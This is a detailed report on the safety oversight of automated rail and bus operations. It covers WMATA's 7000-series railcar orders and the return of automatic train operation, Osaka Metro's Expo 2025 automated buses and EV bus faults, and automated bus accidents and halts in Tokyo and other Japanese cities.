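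WMATA began returning the cars to service in December 2021 under a plan to which the commission had no technical objections, then on 23 December stopped adding more while it reviewed its inspection data. Six days later the commission issued a second order, keeping the whole series out of service until WMATA revised the plan. Progressive Railroading reported that at least five of 40 cars did not meet the plan's criteria. The commission found this by checking individual cars against the plan after approving it.

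*WMATA OK'd to Return More 7000 Railcars into Service* (Roman, 2022) describes a further stage in October 2022. The Blue, Orange and Silver lines could use cars whose wheels had been pressed onto their axles at a higher force. The Red, Yellow and Green lines could also use a limited number of cars a day with wheels pressed on at the older, lower force. WMATA expected the extra cars to relieve crowding on the Red Line and help it open an extension of the Silver Line, which gives some idea of how the halt had affected passengers.

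WMATA eventually rebuilt the axles on all 748 cars. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission closed both orders on 7 August 2026, almost five years after the derailment, in its letter *Acceptance and Close out of 2021 7000-Series Railcar Orders* (2026). Its conditions, which include a calibrated digital gauge and formal training for the mechanics who measure the wheels, remain in force. The letter also notes that some 7000-series cars carried instruments recording how the vehicle and track interacted, but WMATA's engineers began reviewing those records regularly only under the return plan. Similarly, the Yokohama company's train had recorded the loss of voltage before the crash, but nobody was checking the record.

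### The return of automatic driving

The commission selects some projects for close review, and WMATA cannot put these into passenger service until the commission concurs that WMATA has identified and dealt with the hazards. Automatic operation was one of these projects, and the commission decided on it line by line. It also allowed trains to return to the higher speeds the railway was designed for.

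| Lines | Commission's decision | Automatic operation resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Concurred on 9 December 2024 | 15 December 2024 |
| Green and Yellow | Declined for the Green Line in April 2025, concurred for both in May | 23 May 2025 |
| Blue, Orange and Silver | Concurred by June 2025 | 15 June 2025 |

An operator always stays in the cab. WMATA does not use automatic mode in bad weather, when trains in both directions share one track, or when people are working on the tracks.

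The problem was station overruns, in which a train stops past the end of the platform and cannot let passengers on or off. By 5 April 2025 the Red Line had recorded 212 overruns in 674,249 automatic stops, about one in 3,200, according to WMATA's *Automatic Train Operations Update* (2025), a presentation to its board. Monthly overruns had fallen from 84 at first to 46, and there were 13 in the last three weeks. The commission compared the total with 144 on the entire rail system in 2023. Its systems engineering director, Paul Smith, told the commissioners that the automatic system "cannot be relied upon to make station stops at fixed locations", as quoted in WTOP's *A warning for Metro about expanding automated train service*.

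WMATA downloads the train's data after each overrun to determine whether the car, the trackside equipment or the operator was responsible. The data led WMATA to a fault at Judiciary Square, the worst station for overruns, where 7000-series cars were falsely detecting the trackside coils that help a train find its stopping point. WMATA could read its own records but needed the manufacturer for the tests that began on 7 April. The commission allowed the Green and Yellow lines to start in May after WMATA had updated the software on these cars and checked that operators were following the rules.

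Those two lines had fewer overruns than the Red Line had at its start, but the number rose again when the last three lines joined. In an inspection report, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (2025) counted 580 overruns in automatic mode in June 2025, compared with 13 in June 2024, when operators drove every train. WMATA planned to cut the approach speed at Arlington Cemetery from 65 to 50 mph. In all of 2025, the commission counted 2,782 reported safety events, of which 1,904 were overruns in manual or automatic mode. Only ten events involved a train exceeding its regulated speed, and the annual report does not show how many of those were in automatic mode.

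### WMATA's complaints and the commission's reply

WMATA told its board in April 2025 that it was ready to start automatic operation on the Green Line but that the commission had declined to concur. WMATA had evaluated more than 1,300 station stops in tests and qualified 158 of the line's 162 operators. Automatic operation at design speed on every line would save about $7 million in the 2026 financial year. It had already shortened the Red Line's end-to-end journey from 70 to 66 minutes, so WMATA could run two fewer trains there without reducing service.

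WMATA also argued that waiting posed a safety risk. Since automatic operation began, no Red Line train had passed a red signal, while manually driven trains on other lines had done so three times. Those numbers are too small to prove much, but an automatic system that obeys signal commands should reduce this kind of error. WMATA also objected to treating overruns as safety events, since the Federal Transit Administration does not require reports of them and, to WMATA's knowledge, no comparable agency counts them this way.

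WMATA's comparison with two other agencies supports its case less than it seems to. The other agencies' trains stopped accurately 99.98% of the time, against 99.97% in Washington, but their platforms are two cars longer than their trains. Most Washington trains have eight cars and fill the platform, so there is no room for error. The other agencies also let passengers on and off after some overruns, which WMATA does not.

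The commission replied that a train beyond the platform could hit track workers or equipment, and that passengers might be unable to escape to the platform in an emergency. WMATA answered that worker protection does not depend on who or what drives the train. That is reasonable, particularly as automatic mode is off when workers are on the tracks, but it does not address evacuation.

The commission also did not use its strongest power. Mayer said that it had not ordered the Red Line back to manual operation because it wanted to give WMATA "an opportunity to keep working on the issue", according to FOX 5 DC's *Washington Metrorail Safety Commission raises concerns about automated trains, overruns*. Refusing to extend a system that was already running put pressure on WMATA without taking anything away from passengers. The delay was also modest, with the Green Line starting about six weeks later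 than planned. The last lines started two weeks after the date in WMATA's April timetable, but still before the beginning of the financial year for which it had calculated the savings.

The next dispute may be over whether trains need an operator in the cab. McMurray (2026) reported in *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* that Washington officials advanced a plan in October 2026 that could let computers fully control the Red Line. The project would take years and still faces financial and technical hurdles. Station overruns would matter more on such a train, because there might be no staff on board to help passengers who could not reach the platform.

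### A federal rule for rail only

The commission's routine duties come from the federal State Safety Oversight rule, 49 CFR Part 674, under which a state agency oversees each rail transit system. The agency sets a written standard, receives accident reports, ensures that accidents are investigated, follows up on corrections and audits the operator's safety plan over a three-year cycle. The Federal Transit Administration supervises these agencies. In September 2026, for example, it closed its remaining special directive to the Massachusetts agency that oversees Boston's transit system, following a safety review that began in 2022, according to METRO Magazine's *FTA Ends Direct Oversight of MBTA Safety Actions* (2026). The 2021 order cited this federal role, but relied on the interstate compact for the power to remove vehicles.

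Part 674 covers "rail fixed guideway" systems, whether or not a person is driving, so it does not apply to a driverless bus or van on a city street. Bus agencies write their own safety plans under a different rule, Part 673, and no state rail-safety agency inspects their vehicles or receives a report within two hours.

WMATA's control centre handles buses as well as trains, but the compact limits the commission to the rail system. If WMATA ran automated buses and one developed a dangerous fault, the commission could not order the others back to the depot. Giving it that power would probably require amending the compact, with matching laws in all three jurisdictions and the consent of Congress.

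## Osaka Metro's automated buses at Expo 2025

Japan required Osaka Metro to get approvals under three separate laws before it could run automated buses at Level 4. For the 2025 World Exposition in Osaka, the city-owned company applied for these itself and ran the service in its own name, although other companies had built the buses and converted them to drive themselves. The service then had two minor accidents, and Osaka Metro traced both to the driving system. Separately, faults in the buses themselves led the company to abandon all 190 electric buses it had bought from the same supplier, EV Motors Japan.

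### Three approvals

| Date in 2025 | Law | What Osaka Metro obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 18 February | Road Transport Vehicle Act | Approval of the bus as a Level 4 vehicle, with operating conditions attached |
| 2 April | Road Traffic Act | The police permit for "specified automated operation" |
| 4 April | Road Transport Act | Approval of a change to its business plan as a bus operator |

The transport ministry approved the vehicle, and its Kinki District Transport Bureau announced the approval in *近畿初！ 自動運転車（レベル４）認可* (2025). The approval covered a 10.5-metre electric bus made by EV Motors Japan, running at up to 35 km/h on about 2.5 kilometres of fixed route in and around a park-and-ride car park. The notice lists Osaka Metro as both applicant and operator. In Europe the manufacturer would have applied, but here the operator had to answer for a system that others had made.

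The police permit involves a specified automated operation supervisor (特定自動運行主任者). At the Expo, an attendant on board filled this role and watched the system while the bus drove itself at Level 4. Osaka Metro also used the Expo to test a control room, because it wants to run later services with no supervisor on board, which would require remote monitoring.

### What ran, and at which level

The line linked the car park on Maishima, an artificial island, by bridge to the Expo site on Yumeshima, a round trip of about 10.5 kilometres. The buses ran at Level 4 on the approved 2.5 kilometres and at Level 2 elsewhere. The company listed seven passengers and one driver among those on board during the July accident, so one employee probably supervised the bus at Level 4 on one stretch of road and was responsible for driving it on the next. Osaka Metro's president, Hideaki Kawai, later said it was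 difficult to judge when the driver should step in.

Osaka Metro (2026) reported in January 2026 that its automated buses ran on 83 of the Expo's 184 days. They made about 2,800 trips, carried about 41,800 people and covered about 13,000 kilometres in automated mode. Level 4 operation took place on 43 days and accounted for about 1,500 of those kilometres, 1,100 of the trips and 10,100 of the passengers.

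Neither accident happened at Level 4, but 1,500 kilometres is too short a distance to show that Level 4 was safe. A system that caused an accident every 500 kilometres on average would still have about a one in 20 chance of covering 1,500 kilometres without one.

A second line ran inside the Expo grounds with smaller, 6.99-metre buses. It carried about 40,400 people at what Osaka Metro called "Level 4 equivalent", with a driver on board. In October 2025 the governor of Osaka, Hirofumi Yoshimura, told a meeting of the prefecture's council on new transport, without making this distinction, that about 70,000 people had travelled safely at Level 4, according to the council's minutes. Osaka Metro counted only about 10,100 passengers on Level 4 trips on the public-road line.

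In the control room, three screens of about 100 inches showed the position and condition of seven automated buses, four on the car-park line and three inside the grounds. Staff could also follow the video from a single bus on a desk monitor. Among other lessons, Osaka Metro learned from the trial how to alert staff when a vehicle develops a fault.

The buses also relied on equipment along the road. Some traffic signals sent them the number of seconds left before the light changed, so they could slow down gently. On the bridge, where satellite positioning was unreliable, they followed magnets in the road and paint that their sensors could detect. Weeds beside the route sometimes set off the brakes and had to be cut. The same bus might therefore perform worse on a street without this equipment and upkeep.

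### The wall, 28 April 2025

Fifteen days after the Expo opened, a driver was manually driving an empty bus to a waiting area in the car park. When the bus stopped, the parking brake did not engage, and the bus rolled into a concrete wall about 50 centimetres high. The driver was not hurt.

Osaka Metro traced the failure to the automated driving system, even though the system was not driving. The system had detected an error message on the vehicle's internal network and run a reset routine. Because of a wrong setting, the routine sent data at a speed the vehicle could not handle. Press reports collected in the OECD's *Osaka Expo Autonomous Bus Crash Caused by AI System Communication Error* put the speed at 500 kilobits per second and said a flood of error data blocked the brake command. Osaka Metro corrected the setting and confirmed that the system used the right speed at other times, but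 it did not identify what caused the original error message.

A human driver is usually the fallback when an automated system misbehaves. Here, the automated system was still connected to the network that carried the brake command, and the system blocked that command while a person was driving. Manual mode is a reliable fallback only if the operator can isolate the automated system from the brakes.

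Accounts differ on where the driver was. Osaka Metro's January 2026 report says only that one driver was on board. The day after the accident, the company said the driver had stopped the bus manually and got off, according to a Kyodo story carried by Japan Today. *An Osaka Metro autonomous EV bus rolled into a concrete wall*, an entry in The Machine Record's case database, says that after an error appeared on the dashboard, the driver switched to manual mode, let two passengers off, and left the seat to fetch a phone and look up the manual.

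The differences matter because they affect who is blamed. A driver who leaves the seat of a bus on a slope looks careless, and this one could easily have become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The Machine Record reported that Osaka Metro initially investigated both the driver's conduct and a mechanical fault. Six weeks later Osaka Metro blamed the setting, and its final account does not criticise the driver.

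### The kerb, 21 July 2025

The second accident happened in passenger service at Level 2. On a viaduct on Yumeshima, a bus returning from the Expo scraped its right front wheel along the kerb of the central reservation for three metres. Nobody was hurt.

The buses had two ways of working out their position. Map matching compares a laser scan of the surroundings with a stored three-dimensional map. The alternative uses satellite signals with a correction that makes them accurate to a few centimetres. Osaka Metro described the sequence as follows:

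1. The bus reached a point where it had to load the next section of the map.
2. The processor was overloaded, so the map loaded late and the position estimate became inaccurate.
3. The system switched to satellite positioning and drove on.
4. It switched back to map matching, which was still wrong and placed the bus too far left in its lane.
5. The system steered right to correct an error that did not exist, and the bus moved quickly towards the kerb.
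6. The driver reacted at once but could not avoid the kerb.

The late map became dangerous when the system returned to map matching without checking that the two position estimates agreed. Osaka Metro changed the processing to reduce the load, and the system now returns to map matching only when the two positions are close together.

The driver was responsible for the bus at Level 2 but had almost no time to act. Osaka Metro itself said the driver reacted immediately but too late, which suggests that supervision could not have prevented this accident. Supervision could have reduced the harm if the bus had kept going.

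Automated buses in other cities had similar problems. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government found that a bus in Hachioji, in western Tokyo, swerved into a tree in August 2025 after using out-of-date position data. In February 2026 a bus in Sakai, just south of Osaka, drifted 15 centimetres and touched a temporary platform at 3 km/h. According to the City of Sakai's *SMI 都心ライン実証実験を再開します* (2026), the bus switched to map matching when its satellite reception became unstable about 50 metres before the stop, and reception recovered about 10 metres before it. Osaka Metro had presented findings on switching between positioning methods four days earlier. The two buses may have used different software, but a team that knew about the Osaka accident would have had reason to test how its bus switched between methods.

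### Who halted the buses and who restarted them

Osaka Metro decided on both halts itself. After the April accident it suspended five automated buses, including the damaged one, and used buses with drivers instead. In July it took the damaged bus out of service and had drivers operate three others of the same type manually, according to the council's August minutes, Osaka Prefecture's *新モビリティ導入検討協議会 第５回議事録* (2025). Service continued both times because the operator had ordinary buses and drivers available.

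On 11 June the company also announced the cause of the April accident, and it began test runs on public roads the next day. A trade newspaper reported that Advanced Smart Mobility (先進モビリティ), a developer of automated driving technology, had confirmed that the problem was limited to a particular vehicle. The car-park line was running automatically again by 11 October, when Osaka Metro surveyed the line's passengers. Osaka Metro's report does not name any outside body that checked its findings or approved either restart. In Washington, by contrast, WMATA needed the commission's written approval to return its 7000-series cars to service.

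The Level 4 approvals were a limited check on these accidents, since one bus was under manual control and the other was operating at Level 2. A regulator would also have needed powers over the driving system at Level 2 to oversee it on most of the route.

The council questioned Osaka Metro in public, which makes it a forum in Bovens's sense. On 1 August 2025 the vice-governor, Takekazu Morioka, asked about the cause of the July accident, and an executive replied that the company was still investigating. At the next meeting, in October, members asked about vehicle inspections, weeds and booking, but not about the cause of the accident. The prefecture was also Osaka Metro's partner in a plan to run the automated buses in Minami-Kawachi, a rural area in the south-east of the prefecture. The governor began both meetings by thanking the company. A partner with a stake in the project is likely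 to question the company less sharply than an independent regulator would.

### Faults in the buses themselves

Only a few of the 190 electric buses drove themselves. About 150 served the Expo and 40 ran on-demand routes in the city, according to Particle.news' *Osaka Metro Starts Moving Faulty Expo EV Buses From ‘Graveyard’ Lot*. EV Motors Japan, based in Kitakyushu, sold the buses, which a Chinese contractor built.

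Osaka Metro counted 832 faults in these buses during the Expo, 243 of which disrupted service. The figures are from the company's investigation report of 17 July 2026, as described in J-CAST ニュース's *大阪メトロが「漫然とEVMJに丸投げ」万博EVバス問題を読売テレビが特集 中国メーカーに製造委託の内幕も* (2026). Some buses moved off after stopping, and on others the brakes failed. The first symptom looks just like the April accident, which the driving system caused. An operator cannot tell from a bus's behaviour whether the vehicle or the driving system is at fault, so it needs data from both.

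In April 2024, Osaka Metro decided to buy the electric buses even though a company it had hired to adapt them for automated driving had already reported brake failures, unexpected steering and broken motor control units. Osaka Metro therefore had evidence of these faults from a company that had worked on the buses and was not selling them.

One explanation is political. According to the motoring journalist Kumiko Kato, whose reporting Brasor (2026) summarises in *Media watch*, Osaka's bus company first planned to buy from the Chinese manufacturer BYD, but the trade ministry insisted on a Japanese supplier and Osaka Metro told the company to consider EV Motors Japan. Kato also says that the buses were assembled in China for export only and did not go through Chinese safety certification. This is a second-hand account of one journalist's findings, but it suggests that industrial policy may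 have counted for more than the condition of the buses.

On 3 September 2025, late in the Expo, the transport minister ordered EV Motors Japan to inspect every bus it had sold, and on 17 October he announced that 113 of 317 had faults, including damaged brake hoses. Kato thought the true number was higher because the company had checked the buses itself, by eye. Ministry officials inspected the company on 20 October, a week after the Expo closed.

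On 28 November EV Motors Japan recalled 85 of its 6.99-metre buses, 35 of them Osaka Metro's. The front brake hoses could rub against the body when the driver turned the wheel, and a hole worn in a hose would weaken the brakes. The company finished the repairs by 15 January 2026, according to the papers for the council's January 2026 meeting. The recall did not cover the longer model used on the car-park line, so the defect had nothing to do with either automated-bus accident.

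| Fault | Bus | Who was driving | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking brake did not engage, April 2025 | 10.5 m | A driver, manually | Driving system, after an unexplained error on the vehicle's network |
| Steered into kerb, July 2025 | 10.5 m | System at Level 2 | Driving system |
| Brake hoses rubbing, recalled November 2025 | 6.99 m | Any driver | Vehicle design |
| Broken suspension mounting, February 2026 | 6.99 m | Test run on the supplier's track | Vehicle, cause unknown a month later |

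### The test that ended the fleet

Before using the smaller buses in Minami-Kawachi as it had planned, Osaka Metro arranged a tougher test than the law requires. From 30 January 2026, EV Motors Japan inspected four buses in detail, with Osaka Metro's staff present. Each bus was then to cover 5,000 kilometres on a track with cobbles, bumps and gradients of up to 20%, and one was to continue to 20,000 kilometres.

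On 25 February, after about 2,700 kilometres, the test crew heard an unusual noise near the rear axle of one bus. The mounting of the lateral rod, which stops the axle from moving sideways, had broken. EV Motors Japan said that, in the worst case, the axle could shift and make the bus hard to control. Osaka Metro told the prefecture the next day, and the supplier reported the failure to the ministry on 27 February.

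A month later, at the council meeting on 26 March, a prefectural official asked whether the inspection had given any warning. Osaka Metro replied that, according to EV Motors Japan, there had been no cracks, deformation or looseness. When asked whether the ministry had given the supplier any new instructions, it said it did not know. Osaka Metro owned the buses, had commissioned the test and had staff at the inspections, but the minutes show that it still depended on the supplier to explain the result.

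On 31 March Osaka Metro decided never to use any of its EV Motors Japan buses again. According to the minutes of the council's ninth meeting, Kawai said in June that Osaka Metro could not find a way to ensure the safety and long-term reliability it wanted. The ministry had not banned the buses, but Osaka Metro, as their owner, imposed a stricter standard than the regulator's.

Kitakyushu, the supplier's home city, instead resumed using three buses for purposes such as taking children to a special-needs school. It had suspended them when EV Motors Japan entered civil rehabilitation, a court-supervised process for companies in financial trouble. KBC's *北九州市 ＥＶバスの運行を１１日から再開* (2026) reports that the city brought them back in July 2026, after the national government had found no safety problem and another company had agreed to maintain them. On 18 September one of them would not move off at a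 junction until the driver put it back into gear, and the city withdrew that bus until it knew the cause, according to KBC's *北九州で運行再開したEVバスで発進トラブル* (2026). Trying the buses again is easier for a city with three of them and an older one in reserve than it would have been for Osaka Metro, which would have had to maintain 190.

### What survived the change of bus

Osaka Metro chose a diesel bus, the Hino Poncho, for Minami-Kawachi. Its group had run the model since 2012 and had its own arrangements for maintaining it, and the bus could be fitted with the driving system used at the Expo. Test runs without passengers were due to begin in July 2026, eight months late, and to last about five months. Passengers may board once the bus keeps close enough to its planned path and accelerates and stops smoothly. Osaka Metro will share the test results with the prefecture before deciding when to let passengers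 board, so the restart will have more outside scrutiny than the Expo service had.

In March the governor had asked whether changing buses would mean starting over. Mitsuji Mametani, a director, replied that the know-how belonged to Osaka Metro and that changing the vehicle was not a technical problem, but that fitting and adjusting the system for a new route would take about three months. The company had kept its driving technology separate from one manufacturer's bus, so it could drop the manufacturer and continue the project. It still aims for Level 4 automation on the whole route by the end of March 2029.

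### Who pays

Osaka Metro recorded a special loss of about ¥6.7 billion and judged the buses unusable for public transport. Kawai, who was president at the time of the purchase and had since become chairman, was one of three executives who resigned or took a demotion over it.

The company also told the City of Osaka, its shareholder, that it would return more than ¥4 billion in national, prefectural and city subsidies, according to Particle.news' *Osaka Metro to Return EV Bus Subsidies, Presses Supplier on Costs*. The city gains nothing overall from its share of the repayment because it owns the company.

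The subsidy rules may also discourage an operator from giving up on bad buses. According to Brasor's summary of Kato's account, an operator must keep a subsidised electric bus in operation for at least five years or repay the money, but a bus counts as operating as long as the company still owns it. On that reading, Osaka Metro could have kept the subsidies by leaving its buses parked, but would have had to repay them if it gave the buses up within five years. More than 100 of the buses stood idle on its land in the east of the city.

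Osaka Metro said that it would ask EV Motors Japan to cover its costs and might sue if the company refused. It also told the company to remove the buses by the end of June. But the buses' faults had already badly weakened the company's finances. Ikuyo, a car-industry company, agreed in August 2026 to take over the bus business, then withdrew because the price, based on the court's valuation, was higher than it had expected. On 8 December EV Motors Japan stopped trading and announced that it would go into bankruptcy, according to KBC's *「EVモーターズ・ジャパン」事業譲渡を断念し事業停止 破産手続きへ* (2026). It expected bankruptcy proceedings to begin about a month after the court ended the rehabilitation, which it thought would happen in December. Unless Osaka Metro holds security for its claim, it will have to share whatever is left with the other creditors.

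## Tokyo's automated bus crash in Hachioji

Osaka Metro ran its automated buses itself and explained its own accidents. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government instead hired a company for its automated bus trial in Hachioji, and that company hired two more. On 29 August 2025, the seventh day of the trial, the bus swerved into a tree, and three people on board were slightly injured. The cause was a software flaw that dated from the system's development and went undetected during preparations for the trial.

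### The chain of contractors

The bus connected a residential area with Takao Station, and the Tokyo Metropolitan Government wanted to study what such a line requires of the road. The government's account of the crash, *八王子市（高尾地区）における自動運転バスの衝突事故* (2025), lists the engineering consultancy Nippon Koei as the contractor. Nippon Koei's subcontractors were BOLDLY, a SoftBank company that operates automated vehicles, and the local bus company Nishi Tokyo Bus.

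The bus was an E-city L6, a type that already had Level 4 approval elsewhere. In Hachioji it ran at Level 2, with a driver at the wheel. Level 4 approval comes with specific operating conditions, as Osaka Metro's did, so approval elsewhere was weak evidence that the bus would perform well on a different road.

The government could question Nippon Koei directly, but formally it was Nippon Koei's job to question BOLDLY. The published account does not identify the developer of the driving software or the driver's employer. The government later addressed its request for corrections to the *jigyōsha* (事業者), a general word for a business that could mean any company in the chain.

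### What the software did

The bus left Takao Station with 12 passengers and three staff and drove itself along National Route 20 at 20 to 25 km/h. At about 11.31 a.m., it suddenly turned left while travelling at about 20 km/h and hit a roadside tree at about 10 km/h. The impact damaged the left side of the windscreen.

The control software was supposed to read a new target position and heading every tenth of a second and steer towards it. Old targets stayed in its memory, and just before the swerve, the software failed to read the current target and used one that was 22 seconds old. At 20 km/h, a bus travels more than 120 metres in 22 seconds, so the old target was probably well behind it. To steer back to that target, the software commanded the wheels to turn about 25 degrees to the left.

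The bus had a limit on sharp steering to prevent skidding and rolling over, which are mainly dangers at higher speeds. The limit blocked sudden steering commands at around 30 km/h, but at around 20 km/h the software could still command more than a full turn of the steering wheel. Buses need to turn tightly at low speed to get round corners, so a low-speed limit has to distinguish a normal corner from a sudden command on a straight road.

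The collision avoidance failed for a different reason. The software planned a new path without accounting for the wheels already pointing left, then checked that path for obstacles. The tree was not on the planned path, so the software did not brake, but the bus could not follow that path and hit the tree. No separate system monitored the bus's actual movement. Yokohama's station equipment had a similar weakness, because it checked the wrong pair of wires.

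Simulator tests and analysis of the system's logs reproduced the flaw. It is unclear from the government's account whether the E-city L6 buses with Level 4 approval used the same control software. If they did, the approval process also missed the flaw.

### What the government demanded

In December 2025, the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's Bureau of Urban Development followed up on the government's November account by setting out three corrections and three changes to its own procedures.

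| Fault | Correction |
|---|---|
| Software used a 22-second-old target | Put a time on every target, and use only those that match the current time |
| No limit on sharp steering at low speed | Make the vehicle refuse unnecessary sharp steering at any speed |
| Obstacle check covered only the planned path | Include the angle of the wheels in the plan, and add a separate braking system that works from the sensors |

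When choosing a vehicle, the bureau itself will now check safety performance in detail, including how the vehicle handles the faults behind this crash. Before a service starts, it will carry out the usual test runs and also confirm that functions such as collision avoidance work. Drivers at Level 2, whom it calls "fail-safe drivers", will practise responding to sudden steering caused by a software fault at a test site. The bureau planned to include these measures in the guidelines it gives to companies and municipalities in Tokyo.

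### Which checks could have caught the flaw

Checks at the selection stage had the best chance of preventing the crash, although they would probably not have found the flaw, because nobody was likely to ask about 22-second-old targets before one had caused a crash. But the bureau could have asked whether the bus had a braking system independent of the driving software, and at what speeds the steering limit applied. Honest answers would have exposed both gaps without running the bus. A separate braking system might then have prevented the collision or made it less severe, whatever had caused the swerve.

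Checking before service whether the bus stopped for an obstacle placed in front of it would probably not have exposed the old-target flaw, because the bus could detect an obstacle on its planned path. Ordinary test runs would have revealed the flaw only if it had happened to occur during one of them, and the bus had been carrying passengers for six days before it did. Deliberately feeding the software old data is a more reliable test. The developer could have done that in a simulator at any time, while the government would have needed the developer's help.

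Driver training cannot find software flaws and would have a limited effect in a crash like this. A bus at 20 km/h covers about 5.6 metres a second, so if the driver takes one second to react, the bus has already travelled most of the way to a roadside tree. Osaka Metro's driver reacted at once in July 2025 and still hit the kerb. Practice could worthwhilely help drivers react faster and reduce the force of an impact, but the term "fail-safe driver" overstates what a person can do.

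### Who investigates in a chain

The government attributed the Hachioji crash to three technical faults and to no mistake by the driver. The findings were different for an earlier accident involving BOLDLY, then called SB Drive, in Tokyo's Marunouchi district in March 2020. According to a summary from the transport ministry (国土交通省), a small automated bus made by the French company Navya touched a parked car during preparations for a trial. The bus had begun to slow down, but then briefly lost track of the car and sped up. The operator on board applied a weak manual brake, which cancelled the strong automatic braking that the bus triggered a moment later. About half a second later, the operator switched to the strong manual brake, too late to avoid the car.

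Navya analysed the logs, ran simulations and tested the vehicle. It concluded that the vehicle had no fault, and that the operator could have avoided contact by leaving the brakes alone or pressing the emergency stop at once. After further checks, BOLDLY named the operator's action as the direct cause and said the unstable sensor had prompted it. This conclusion may be right, but the operator had done roughly what a Level 2 driver is supposed to do, and the design let a light touch on the brake override a hard one. A manufacturer investigating its own product has little reason to emphasise that design problem, and the operator is the person Elish would expect to take the blame.

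BOLDLY investigated a 2023 collision in its own Level 2 trial in Fukuoka, which it was running for a local consortium with a vehicle made by Auve Tech. It suspended the vehicle from 26 November. In *福岡市での自動運転車両の接触事故後の運行再開について* (2023), BOLDLY reported that the cause was the route just after one bus stop and that the driving system had worked as intended. It had settled with the other party. Before restarting on 8 December, BOLDLY had to report the cause and its remedies to the police, who accepted the remedies and gave permission. The police were therefore an outside check on the restart, although they were judging BOLDLY's own findings.

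A public body at the top of such a chain can use its contract with the main contractor to require that every subcontractor, including the software's developer, hand over logs and allow outside tests. Without that clause, the public body depends on the voluntary cooperation of companies it did not hire.

### The kerb at Shin-Kiba

Six months after the Hachioji crash, another part of the same government had an accident it could not immediately explain. At about 4.20 p.m. on 27 February 2026, the right front wheel of a shuttle bus hit the kerb of the central reservation near Shin-Kiba Station, in eastern Tokyo. The bus, a Minibus 2.0 from the Japanese driving-software developer Tier IV, could run at Level 2 automation. The driver and two passengers were unhurt, and the wheel had only a few scratches.

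That day the government's port bureau announced in *シャトルバス（自動運転機能レベル２搭載）の接触事故の発生について* (2026) that it was still investigating the cause, including whether the bus had been in automated or manual mode. Press reports the next day, listed in The Machine Record's *A Tokyo Metropolitan Government autonomous-function shuttle bus struck a median-strip curb*, still described the mode as unknown.

Which mode the bus was in matters little for traffic law, because a Level 2 driver is responsible in either mode. It matters a great deal for safety, because a driver's mistake affects one bus, while a software fault may affect every bus with the same software. A log of the kind the European regulation requires would show the mode. A few hours is a short time, and the bureau may have wanted to be sure before answering. Still, an operator that needs the vendor to tell it which mode its bus was in cannot quickly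 decide which other buses to stop.

The transport ministry's handout for local committees, *地域コミッティ向け事故事例紹介*, includes cases in which a driver misjudged whether the bus was driving itself, once because the driver looked away and once because the driver trusted the system too much. In the trials it collects cases from, the ministry knew of one accident related to automated functions in 2022, two in 2023 and five in 2024. It attributes the rise to the growing number of trials and warns that the figures cover only the accidents it knows about and are not a national total.

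The government responded widely to the Shin-Kiba accident. The port bureau replaced the shuttle with buses that had no automated functions. The Transportation Bureau, which runs the city's Toei buses, was about to start its own trial. Its notice (2026) had announced free rides from 1 March between Shin-Kiba Station and a science museum on a full-size Isuzu bus running at Level 2. According to The Machine Record, the bureau postponed the trial because its bus used the same type of system as the shuttle. A halt based on vehicle type would not have covered this trial, which was to use a larger bus from another maker. The bureau rescheduled the trial for 21 to 29 June, according to Washinmura's *Autonomous Driving Trial to be Conducted on Toei Bus* (2026).

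### Halts in Sakai, Komatsu and Toyooka

Other Japanese cities also stopped automated buses in 2026 after minor accidents at Level 2.

| Place | Accident | What the public body stopped | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakai | Touched a platform, 3 February | The trial | 24 February, without public rides |
| Komatsu | Touched a kerb, 13 May | The bus involved | Announced 28 July |
| Toyooka | Scraped a stone wall, 9 November | The trial | Not expected in 2026 |

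Sakai was trying to stop its bus 7 centimetres from a temporary platform. Osaka Metro's findings might have helped the city foresee the bus's drift, but the test set-up also contributed to it. Magnets in the road were supposed to correct the bus's position, but they were out of line with its path to the platform, and the bus did not read them well enough. The city had put up marks to help people on board notice if the bus was out of position, but the driver, two safety staff and a city official on board could not see the error. The city suspended the bus the same day until it knew the cause.

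The City of Sakai published the cause 17 days after the accident, including shortcomings in its own arrangements. Because the city knew which part of the trial had failed, it could restart another part for the last four days, testing how the bus avoided parked vehicles. Records of manual interventions had shown that parked vehicles were the main obstacle to automated driving. The city postponed the platform tests until the next financial year, by which time the bus is to stop if it misses the magnets and warn the driver if it drifts too far.

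Komatsu, on the Sea of Japan coast, runs its buses between its station and airport all year, so stopping the whole service would have been more disruptive. The city withdrew only the bus that had touched the kerb and used another vehicle. Within a day, the log had shown that the driving system's steering response was late, according to the City of Komatsu's *自動運転バスの縁石との接触事故の発生と今後の対応について* (2026). The city, BOLDLY and Tier IV investigated together, inspecting the steering and re-enacting the accident, first at the bus company's depot and then for three days in June at the station, the city said in July when it announced the restart.

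Three weeks after that announcement, on 18 August, a bus running at Level 2 touched a kerb near the entrance to the same station's bus roundabout, this time with 11 passengers on board. Nobody was hurt. The City of Komatsu again withdrew the vehicle and began an investigation with the same two companies. The second accident may have had a different cause, so it does not prove that the first repair failed. Even so, a careful investigation can clear a bus for service without making another accident much less likely.

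Toyooka's service lasted less than a day. The city wanted to run a bus at Level 2 through Kinosaki Onsen, a hot-spring resort where visitors stroll in the streets, on about 20 weekdays in November and December. 吉田 (2026) wrote in *城崎温泉街で自動運転バスの実証運行 豊岡市が11月から実施へ* that an operator able to drive and an assistant would be on board. The trading company Kanematsu announced in an October 2026 press release that it had won the contract with a vehicle from the South Korean developer Autonomous A2Z. The city's contract specification made the contractor responsible for procuring the vehicle and its equipment. Six organisations took part, including the telecoms company KDDI and the local operator Zentan Bus, according to ケータイ Watch's *KDDIなど6者、兵庫県「城崎温泉」で自動運転バスの実証運行 持続可能な観光・地域交通を目指す* (2026).

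At about 11.30 a.m. on the first day, the bus detected a large oncoming truck, steered left to avoid it and scraped a stone wall. None of the eight people on board was hurt, according to The Machine Record's *An autonomous bus struck a stone wall on its first day*. The city announced the same day that it was suspending the service until it could confirm the bus was safe, Kobe Shimbun (2026) reported. The trial was due to end on 4 December. A day after that, the city said it would be difficult to restart before the end of the year, according to Kobe Shimbun.

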